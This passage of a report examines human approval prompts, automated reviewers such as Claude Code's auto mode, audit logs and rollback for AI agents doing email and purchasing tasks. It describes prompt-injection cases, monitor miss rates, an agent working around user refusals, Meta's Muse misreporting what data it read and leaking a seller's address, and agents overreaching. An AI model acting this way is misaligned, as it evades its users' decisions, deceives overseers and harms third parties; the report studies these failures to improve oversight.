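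Ji and colleagues describe this as a stress test that doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which was measured on real work. The test also dates from April 2026, before Anthropic announced improvements. But ordinary errands often resemble the test's prompts. For example, "Clear out old email" doesn't specify which messages are old or whether to delete them permanently. At AmPermBench's rates, misses would cost the consultant $1.41 per client email, and the reviewer would also block almost a third of the good emails.

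Unreviewed edits can cause problems in office work too. If the agent adds a concession to a contract in a folder the client can open, the client may read it before anyone sends an email. A product that reviews outgoing mail but not edits to shared files would miss the change.

Sharma and colleagues provide the closest evidence on email and payments. On the AgentDojo tasks, auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls by weight, not much better than the 36% for a plain list of tool names. It also left 74 of 581 planted attacks possible. The agent still completed 89% of its tasks with auto mode, compared with 92.4% without it.

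The 30% probably makes auto mode look weaker than it is. Anthropic built it to block harmful actions, but this test also expects it to block harmless ones that the task didn't require, such as checking a bank balance. The researchers set 73% of the labels by their own judgment rather than the benchmark's. They also showed the reviewer each call without any earlier steps. The count of planted attacks avoids the problem with harmless actions, and about one in eight left open is too many for an agent that can move money.

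### Willison's objection

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but he objects to the risks that remain. Auto mode failed to stop 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with human testers (covered in the next section), and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection. He also doubts that any automated reviewer could stop an attack in which every step looks routine, such as installation instructions that lead the agent to download a malicious package.

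How much an 11% miss rate matters depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous and how much damage it can do. If an agent tries one dangerous action a month, the reviewer would let through slightly more than one a year. That may be acceptable if the agent misfiles a newsletter, but not if it sends a client list to a competitor.

Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm if misused. The consultant could, for example, use one agent that reads incoming mail but can't send anything, and another that sends messages but never reads mail from strangers. This would slow down the client errand, since the consultant would have to pass the question from one agent to the other.

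A fixed rule can provide some of the same protection at a lower cost. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules in Claude Code apply even when the user has turned off permission prompts. If an email agent enforced the consultant's rule on contracts in the same way, it would not send the file to a stranger even if the reviewer judged the message harmless. The reviewer would still have to judge messages the rule allows, such as a reply that sends the right client the wrong contract.

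## Do people stop bad actions when they are asked?

In recent experiments, the catch rate for approval prompts ranged from about 5% to 76%, depending on what the prompt showed, how many prompts came before it, and what else the person was doing.

People miss bad requests for two main reasons. One is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal that keeps recurring without consequence. The other is that a prompt can leave out the fact that would reveal the problem, so even someone who reads every word can miss it.

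### Phone permissions and browser warnings

Researchers studied both problems long before AI agents existed. Around 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions before installing it, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online, then interviewed another 25 in a laboratory and watched them install apps. In each group, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation. In the laboratory group, 42% didn't know the permissions existed.

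Even fewer people understood the list, and only 3% of respondents to the online survey correctly answered all three questions about what specific permissions would let an app do. However, a fifth of the laboratory group could describe in detail a time when they cancelled an installation because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that this attentive minority could protect other users by writing app reviews. Other users can't protect the consultant in this way, because only the consultant sees the agent's draft email to a client.

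*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues) summarizes earlier experiments on dialogs and browser warnings. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people a rapid series of identical dialogs and then changed the text, and only 14% noticed immediately. A year later, the same group found that the share of people who noticed a change fell to about a third when they saw the dialog more often. Sunshine and colleagues found that people remembered how they had answered one browser warning and gave the same answer to later ones, even when the risk was different.

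Brain scans suggest that people start getting used to warnings very early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found a large drop in activity in the brain's visual processing centers after only the second exposure to a warning. Vance and colleagues then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days and tracked their eye movements. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 places in a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

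Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week field test, which is more relevant to approval prompts because it measured decisions. They asked 102 students to install three apps a day on their own phones from an unfamiliar app store. The students had to reject any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as charging purchases to their credit card, and passed a quiz on these permissions before starting. At first, they rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example through animation, rejected 76%.

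The students saw about five warnings a day, roughly as many as a careful email agent would show a consultant in a morning. People can therefore become habituated without seeing the dozens of prompts that a coding agent can produce. The students' job was also easier than the consultant's in one respect, because they knew which four requests to refuse.

### Anthropic's planted command

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that compared people with Claude Code's auto mode. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

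Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
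| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both auto mode and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate only from 89.0% with auto mode alone to 89.6%.

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first, but in this experiment the mistakes overlapped. Testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the software missed were also harder for people to catch. A person might add more when reviewing email, where an error can depend on something only the user knows, such as which version of a contract is current. The experiment didn't test such errors.

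The share of dangerous commands that testers stopped also fell as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Habituation may explain the drop, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quick to approve commands from the start.

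Anthropic sells both the agent and the reviewer, and it published the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also had no code or customers of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than someone with a real project. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

The experiment also measured only the share of bad actions caught, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's separate test on ordinary work, described earlier, an early version of auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless calls, which suggests that auto mode doesn't block everything.

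Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In an earlier post, it wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully. The 13.6% figure comes from one group of testers in one setting, and a careful person with something to lose could do much better.

### What approval rates can't show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in its earlier post, and suggests that many users are clicking without reading. They may be, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if 1% of requests were bad, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

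Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them bad, and the user approves 97% and refuses the other 30. Those 30 could include all ten bad requests or none of them, so the catch rate could be anywhere from zero to 100%.

Anthropic notes that users refuse 3% of permission requests but reject 39% of plans. This shows that users don't approve everything an agent proposes. But a plan contains many choices, and a user can reject it because they prefer another approach, so a larger share of plans may deserve rejection. Plans also probably appear less often than permission requests, so users have less chance to get used to them.

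An agent's draft reply to a client is somewhat like a plan, because the consultant reviewing it probably has opinions about the wording. A request to move another newsletter to the trash is more like a routine command. If the comparison holds here, the consultant would pay more attention to the draft, but nobody has measured this.

### Harm in real coding sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions, and the users had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A harm score of seven out of ten meant damage as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

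Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained an action at that severity level or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This evidence comes from real work, unlike the tester experiment, but the comparison is weaker. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, that would lower auto mode's percentage without making it any safer. Many Claude Code users have also written rules that let commands run without a prompt, so some of the harm in the manual sessions may have come from actions that nobody reviewed.

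### Eighteen everyday actions

The tasks in Yan's August 2026 study were closer to the consultant's errands. In the study, 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass nobody had requested. Each participant used one of three permission designs.

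| Design | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review, with doubtful actions sent to the user | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Rules written by the user | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve every action also allowed 94% of the necessary ones, so they weren't refusing everything. Their answers varied widely by action. Only 21% let the agent post publicly that they were traveling, while 88% let it call the airport to confirm a flight. About a third allowed each of the other five actions, which included reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

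Approving overreach isn't always a mistake, since many people would be happy for an agent to call the airport to confirm their flight. Excluding that case raises the catch rate to 68%. But a third of people still let the agent permanently delete a record they hadn't asked it to touch.

The automated reviewer in the second group sent all seven overreach actions to the user, so each one that went ahead had a person's approval. If the software had blocked every action it sent to the user, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including the ride to the airport. Yan tested only one set of automated decisions on 18 scripted actions, so this doesn't show that such a reviewer would find all overreach elsewhere.

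### Why rules that said "ask" didn't help

Participants in the third group wrote one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most decisions came back to them as prompts.

Across the group, the agent attempted 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them, which was 90% of the overreach actions that went ahead.

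These participants approved 67% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40% among people who had to approve every action. Some of this gap could arise because the strictest participants wrote "never" rules and so didn't see those prompts. But their group's overall blocking rate, which includes automatic blocks, was still about 20 percentage points lower. Yan could not determine the reason.

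Yan added more people to this group after random assignment ended, which could have distorted the comparison. But the gap was similar in the original random sample, at 25 points.

Participants' earlier answers also suggest that many people don't stick to their own limits. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants whether an agent should ever take actions like these. In 56 cases, a participant said "never" and later saw a prompt for a similar action. They approved it in 24 of those cases.

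Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without affecting anything useful, but only ten of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't have known in advance that both actions would be overreach, and "ask" may have looked like the cautious choice. Before users choose a rule, an email product could show them examples of what each one would allow, block or turn into a prompt.

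### Why the two catch rates differ

People who approved every action in Yan's study stopped 60% of the overreach, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

- Yan's participants spent about 11 minutes on the whole study and saw at most 18 prompts, so they had little time to become habituated.
- Supervising the agent was their only task, while Anthropic's testers also had coding work to do.
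- Seven of the 18 actions were bad, which gave people a reason to stay alert. Anthropic planted one dangerous command per session.
- Yan described each action in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", while a programmer has to interpret a command.

Habituation seems to explain little of the gap, because Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The share of bad requests may not matter much either, at least in a short session. In Yan's second group, seven of every ten prompts concerned overreach, and people still approved almost half of those.

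The remaining factors are distraction from other work and the difficulty of reading commands. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about distraction. In the study, 303 people did realistic jobs, such as choosing a candidate from a set of résumés or handling email, with help from an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. In some scenarios, experts in the field were more likely to be fooled. The study measured whether people noticed an attack while working, not how they answered approval prompts, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the other catch rates.

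A real consultant would fall somewhere between the two groups. The prompts would be in plain language, as in Yan's study, but the consultant would answer them between meetings and see many more good requests than bad ones. A 60% catch rate therefore looks optimistic for daily use, while 14% may be too low for a clearly worded email prompt.

### What a better prompt can do

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether showing people more information helps them stop bad actions. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt that shows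 only the final step gives the user no reason to refuse.

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, who each judged 12 requests involving email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing. Half of the requests were bad. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests stopped | Good requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
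| The exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect of the steps | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

For the invoices, the last kind of prompt stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would give those rows to the auditor. It also quoted the user's original restriction, but the user had to decide whether the action broke it.

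Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the gain from reorganizing it was less certain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for bad requests was about eight percentage points lower with the summary than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 20 points lower to four points higher. With only 20 people per prompt, the study was too small to show whether the summary worked better than the log.

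The summary also seemed to help less when the problem depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests when they had both the log and the summary.

A fuller prompt is worth the extra time only when an error is costly. With the earlier figures for a client email and the study's catch rates, reading time and missed errors together cost an average of $1.37 per email with the short description and $1.04 with the fullest prompt. If the agent is deleting an old email, where an error costs $10, spending 33 seconds reading would on average cost more than all the harm it could prevent.

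In a real product, the software would have to work out the combined effect by itself. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor to do this, and it detected 89% of 120 violations in a separate test. If the monitor misses a violation, the prompt won't warn the user about it.

### Prompts that nobody reads

In the experiments so far, everyone saw the prompts. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined what happens when people can turn the prompts off. They collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so.

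Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. For example, a user might approve a command to run a setup script without seeing what the script would do. A few reports involved both problems.

In these reports, users more often switched approval off than misunderstood a prompt. The reports can't show what share of bad actions users stop, because people rarely post about a prompt that worked. They also come from coding, where a command's effects can be hard to see from its text. An email prompt can show the whole message, so uninformative prompts should be less common for email, but a tired user could still turn approval off.

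Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 survey participants who answered these questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In response to a separate question, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions.

These figures are self-reported, so they probably overstate how careful people are. Even so, the answers suggest that people ration their attention. More than three-quarters said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

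This habit could work well for email if risky actions look risky, but a client reply with the wrong contract attached looks routine.

A refusal may not stop an agent from doing the same thing another way. One practitioner in the interviews refused several requests from Codex, which eventually stopped asking and carried on with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected those refusals. To prevent workarounds, the software should apply a refusal to the outcome as well as to the particular tool call, so that an email agent can't send a refused attachment as a link instead.

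### What the catch rates mean for the four errands

The earlier comparison of approval and auditing used the 14% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment. The next table adds results from Yan's every-action group and from the fullest prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested. Costs for these two include the time people took per decision, about eight seconds in Yan's study and 33 seconds in Hossain's. The 14% column still uses the assumed three seconds, and the other assumptions are unchanged.

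| Action | Approval, 14% caught | Approval, 60% caught | Approval, 76% caught | Audit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an old email | $0.14 | $0.17 | $0.58 | $0.06 |
| Email a client | $1.77 | $0.94 | $1.04 | $2.01 |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | $0.74 | $0.45 | $0.75 | $0.81 |
| Buy a refundable ticket | $0.74 | $0.45 | $0.75 | $0.45 |

The choice between approval and auditing does not depend much on which study is right. Auditing is cheaper for deletions at every catch rate, and approval is cheaper for client emails and non-refundable tickets. For the refundable ticket, approval at best matches auditing.

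The catch rate matters much more when choosing between a person and an automated reviewer. To match the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on code, a person would have to catch at least 83% of bad client emails, even if their time were free. No group in these studies did that well. But a person who caught 60% would be better than a reviewer that caught only 30%, as auto mode did on the deliberately vague requests that Ji and colleagues wrote.

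## Can a later review find the harm and undo it?

An audit reduces harm only if someone notices the error while it can still be repaired, and the repair works. Most of the evidence on whether people notice errors comes from people checking code or web research. It suggests that people who review an agent's finished work miss many of its errors, often without realizing it.

### Errors that looked fine

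In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each use a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two, it had an error that made an automatic check fail, so participants knew something was wrong. In the other two, it had a "silent defect", an error the check didn't detect. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

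Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. Their confidence was almost as high after a failure as after a success, and it barely changed after they saw the results of their first three solutions. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 out of five for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for the others.

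Few of the failures happened because people didn't look.

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

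In one task, the agent wrote a billing function that ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

When a consultant reviews an agent's reply to a client, a general check for tone and spelling won't reveal that the agent attached last year's contract. The consultant has to look at the date on the file to notice that. A review screen could help by showing that date next to the date of the newest version in the folder.

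Careful checking also takes time. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, although some of the difference may be time spent on the fix itself. The earlier cost comparison allowed 0.6 seconds to audit each action, which is enough to scan a list of deleted newsletters but not to check a contract.

Seeing the agent fail seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak. If the pattern holds for email, a consultant who catches one bad reply may stop looking closely after the next good one.

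Reviewing an inbox differs from this experiment in several ways, some of which favor the consultant. A consultant is usually an expert on their own clients, and advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects while beginners fixed 17%. But four of the six tasks contained an error, while most of an agent's emails would be fine, so the consultant has less reason to stay alert. Participants also reviewed the code before handing it over, when fixing a defect still prevented the harm. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the 39% average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

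### A better review screen

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether a better display would help. They ran three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. All participants worked at a large technology company, but their tasks resembled the consultant's errands more than Python programming does.

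In the first study, participants had the agent run three errands at once and could review its steps and screenshots. The errands were adding a pizza to a shopping cart, collecting tuna recipes, and comparing the price of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets. The person and the agent together got the cart wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipes in five of ten, and the aquarium prices in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer.

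The second study compared three ways of summarizing what the agent had done. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. An email log could mislead a consultant in the same way, because "found the thread, attached the contract, sent the reply" looks reasonable even if the agent attached the wrong contract.

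For the third study, the researchers built a new screen around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 73% with the old screen and 77% with the new one, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either screen, so the gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

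The new screen helped people find errors faster, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But it made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, at 4.8 out of seven compared with 3.6. The researchers suggest that green check marks may be partly responsible. The screen showed a check mark whenever the agent had met a requirement according to its own record, even if it hadn't actually met it. An email product could avoid this by basing its check marks on other sources, such as the file store's date for a contract.

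### Shortcuts that experienced reviewers take

People who review agents' work every day don't check everything. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and they talked about reviewing finished work more than any other kind of oversight.

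As shortcuts, they treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it did, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code looked legitimate.

Some of these shortcuts would be harder for the consultant to use. Email has no equivalent of a test suite, and a "sent" status shows only that the mail server accepted the message. Skimming a list of recipients could reveal a contract sent to a stranger, but not the wrong contract sent to the right client. If the agent answers a client in a language the consultant doesn't read, the consultant mostly has to trust it.

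The developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. One read every line of code meant for a larger system, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. They also found that corrections created more work. An agent asked to fix one problem might change something else, so they had to review everything again. The same could happen if the consultant asks the agent to undo a calendar mistake, since the repair is another set of actions to check.

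### Letting a program read the record first

A program could compare each action with everything the agent had read and show the reviewer any contradictions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this approach. It analyzes the full records of 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those.

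The study concluded that an independent reviewer reading this evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs. That figure comes from a language model's judgments about old records, not from a test of a working reviewer. Still, email threads often contain this kind of evidence. If the client wrote "please use the version I sent on Tuesday" and the agent attached Monday's file, a program could flag the conflict without any knowledge of contracts.

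### What the log has to hold

A reviewer can find only what the log makes visible. For the client reply, a useful log would contain at least six things.

| What the log records | For the client reply | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact details of the action | Full address, complete text and the attached file | Whether the right file went to the right person |
| The request behind it | The consultant's instruction | Whether the consultant asked for this |
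| What the agent had read | The client's email, the contract folder and any other messages | Whether planted text could have caused it |
| Who or what approved it | The consultant, a standing rule or an automated reviewer, and the version they approved | Whether the approval covered this message |
| The result | The mail server's response and the time | Whether and when the message went out |
| The earlier state | A copy of anything the agent deleted or overwrote | How to repair the damage |

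Many logs leave out some of this. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that ran existing agent logs through a monitoring program. The logs rarely recorded approvals and never recorded times. Without that information, the monitor could do little more than flag risky types of action, and it raised alarms on 29.3% of harmless runs. In an inbox, such a monitor might flag every email with an attachment because the log didn't show which ones the consultant had approved.

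Shah and Kathrotia, both of Google, then tested a fuller log on 240 simulated runs. They planted a fault in half of the runs, such as an instruction hidden in a document, a user's restriction lost when the software shortened the session's history, or an old approval that the agent reused. A log of only tool calls revealed 20 of the 120 faults. The full log revealed 118 and showed the step where each one began. When the researchers removed the links between what the agent had read and what it did, the share of faults they could trace to the right step fell from 98% to 48%.

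The researchers designed the faults and the log together, so the full log would probably do worse on real failures. The result still illustrates why a list of sent messages isn't enough to trace an error to a planted instruction.

Storage is a minor obstacle. The records averaged about 500 bytes each, or half a megabyte for a thousand steps, not counting the full text of messages and files. Privacy is a harder problem, since a log of everything the agent has read is a second copy of the consultant's mail. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping the full text in a separate encrypted or restricted store and logging only short codes that identify it.

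### Why the agent shouldn't write its own log

The software that runs the agent should write the log, because the model's own account of what it read or why it acted can be wrong. Shah and Kathrotia also recommend storing the log where the agent can't change it and including in each entry a code computed from the previous entry, so that a reviewer can tell if an entry was altered or deleted. These measures don't help if the agent acts through a route that the software doesn't log, or if the company that stores the log rewrites all of it.

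In the first Magentic-UI study, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two. The cart page or the seller's order confirmation would have been better evidence than the agent's log.

Meta's agent Muse provides more serious examples. According to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d!*, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behavior by Muse. Some Meta employees wrote that it had told them about product orders they hadn't placed and bank balances that weren't theirs. Meta described the cases as isolated and said that many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, meaning the model had made up the information. If so, a user who relied on Muse's messages to review its purchases could try to cancel an order that didn't exist.

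An agent can also be wrong about what it has read. In Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Jason Aten, a journalist at Inc., says Muse suggested an article based on a private text conversation. When he asked how it knew, Muse answered that it could see incoming notifications but had no access to his chat histories. Aten then found that Muse was copying his Mac's message database and had reached row 187,462. This is one person's account, and it's unclear how Muse got access. But a log written by separate software could have established what Muse had read without relying on Muse's own answer.

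Logs written by ordinary software can mislead too. In Michael and Roesner's tests, the browser's log marked Claude's unapproved email draft as requiring no approval, so a reviewer who saw only that entry would conclude that nothing had gone wrong. The log should also record the user's setting at the time.

The surrounding software can even cause the failure. In 25 of 58 runs in one collection that Wang and colleagues examined, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The original labelers blamed a different agent for 21 of these failures.

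### How long each mistake stays repairable

Most repairs have a deadline. Suppose the consultant reviews the log every *T* hours and can repair a certain kind of mistake for *w* hours after it happens. If mistakes happen at random times, the chance that a review comes before the deadline is *w*/*T*, or 100% if *w* is longer than *T*.

If a mail provider keeps deleted messages for 30 days, a daily review gives the consultant plenty of time to recover them. If an "undo send" button works for 30 seconds, a daily review would come in time to stop only about one bad email in 2,900. If a ticket seller allows free cancellation for 24 hours, a daily review always comes in time, but a weekly review does so only one time in seven. These periods are assumptions, and the real ones depend on the provider, the account's settings and the seller's terms. The agent's software could look up each deadline when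 the agent acts and put the most urgent items at the top of the review.

| Mistake | Repair | When it becomes too late | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted a warranty email | Restore it from the trash | When the provider empties the trash | Little |
| Accepted the wrong meeting | Decline it | When the meeting starts, though the cost rises earlier | Guests have rearranged their plans |
| Sent the wrong contract | Send a correction | When the client acts on it | The client has read the old terms |
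| Bought the wrong ticket | Cancel it for a refund | When the seller's refund period ends | Fees, or no seats left for the right show |
| Revealed a private fact | None, or make the fact useless | When the recipient reads it | The recipient still knows |

The deadline for restoring a deleted email matters because the consultant may not miss the warranty until the dishwasher breaks four months later, so a review has to find the deletion before anyone needs the message.

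A correction works best if it arrives before the client opens the first message. If the agent offered an unauthorized discount and the client has accepted it, the consultant may have to choose between honoring the offer and damaging the relationship. Deleting the message from the consultant's "Sent" folder changes nothing for the client and makes the error harder to investigate.

Users can sometimes limit the harm from a disclosed fact by making it obsolete. A bank can replace a card number and a user can change a password, but a home address, a diagnosis or the lowest price a seller would accept is much harder to change. Users also can't take back what an agent has already read, even if they later withdraw its access. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the Los Angeles Times that an agent with access to a credit card account can take in the account's whole transaction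 history within seconds.

### What rollback leaves behind

Rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, often fails to repair an agent's mistake. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have repeated the mistake. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched an outside or shared system, so these figures are weak evidence about sent emails or purchases, where restoring the agent would leave the harm in place.

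In one run the study describes, set in a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" rather than finding Alex's, then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back or recalled the message.

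Rollback can also create new harm. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already completed, including payments. Payment systems often guard against repeats by attaching a unique code to each request and ignoring a second request with the same code. But a restored agent writes its request from scratch. If the software computes the code from the request's wording, a small change produces a new code, and the second payment goes through.

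To prevent this, the software needs a record of completed actions that rollback doesn't erase. Shah and Kathrotia recommend also storing how many times the agent has used each approval. If the consultant approved one $80 ticket and the agent has already bought it, the software should refuse a second purchase, even if the restored agent has no memory of the first.

The reviewer may also need to repair the agent's long-term memory. *Always-On Agents* points out that false information planted in one session can affect the agent's behavior much later, after the original message is gone. If a planted instruction made the agent save a stranger's address as the client's, correcting one email would not prevent the next from going to the stranger. The log should link each saved memory to its source, so that the reviewer can delete the false entry and find any other actions that relied on it.

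### Compensation and staged release

Published work on agents rarely explains clearly how to recover from a bad action. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of the 63, 37 clearly described a record of the agent's actions, but only two clearly described a way to recover from a bad one. Another 38 mentioned recovery without enough detail. One person classified the documents, and companies may have recovery tools that they don't describe publicly. But *Always-On Agents* also found rollback to be rare.

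When software can't reverse an action, it may be able to compensate for it, as in the saga designs described earlier. It might rebook a cancelled reservation or resell a non-refundable ticket. But compensation is also an action in the outside world. A correction to a client needs at least as much care as the original email, and an agent that has misunderstood the situation could send several corrections, each with a new mistake. The consultant should approve the correction even if the original message went out without approval.

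Staged release delays an agent's outside effects instead of trying to reverse them. The agent does its work, but its emails, bookings and payments go into a holding area where a person or program checks them before the software releases them. Shah and Kathrotia cite one such system that reduced irreversible mistakes.

For the consultant, staged release would combine some advantages of approval and auditing. The agent could prepare ten client replies during a flight, and the consultant could review them together after landing. This would make some errors easier to spot, such as two clients' contracts being swapped. But clients still have to wait, as they do with approval prompts, so staged release suits sending a weekly report better than buying a ticket that may sell out in an hour.

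Both methods depend on someone seeing the problem, but the person harmed often can't. Shi and DiFranzo found that only one of the 63 documents clearly described how a person could challenge an action and have it reviewed, and that document was about contestable AI in general, not a working agent. They suggest giving affected people, such as a client whose contract leaked, a notice and a reference number for the action.

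### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a computer keyboard. Muse gave the buyer Robb's home address, and a later review could have done little about it.

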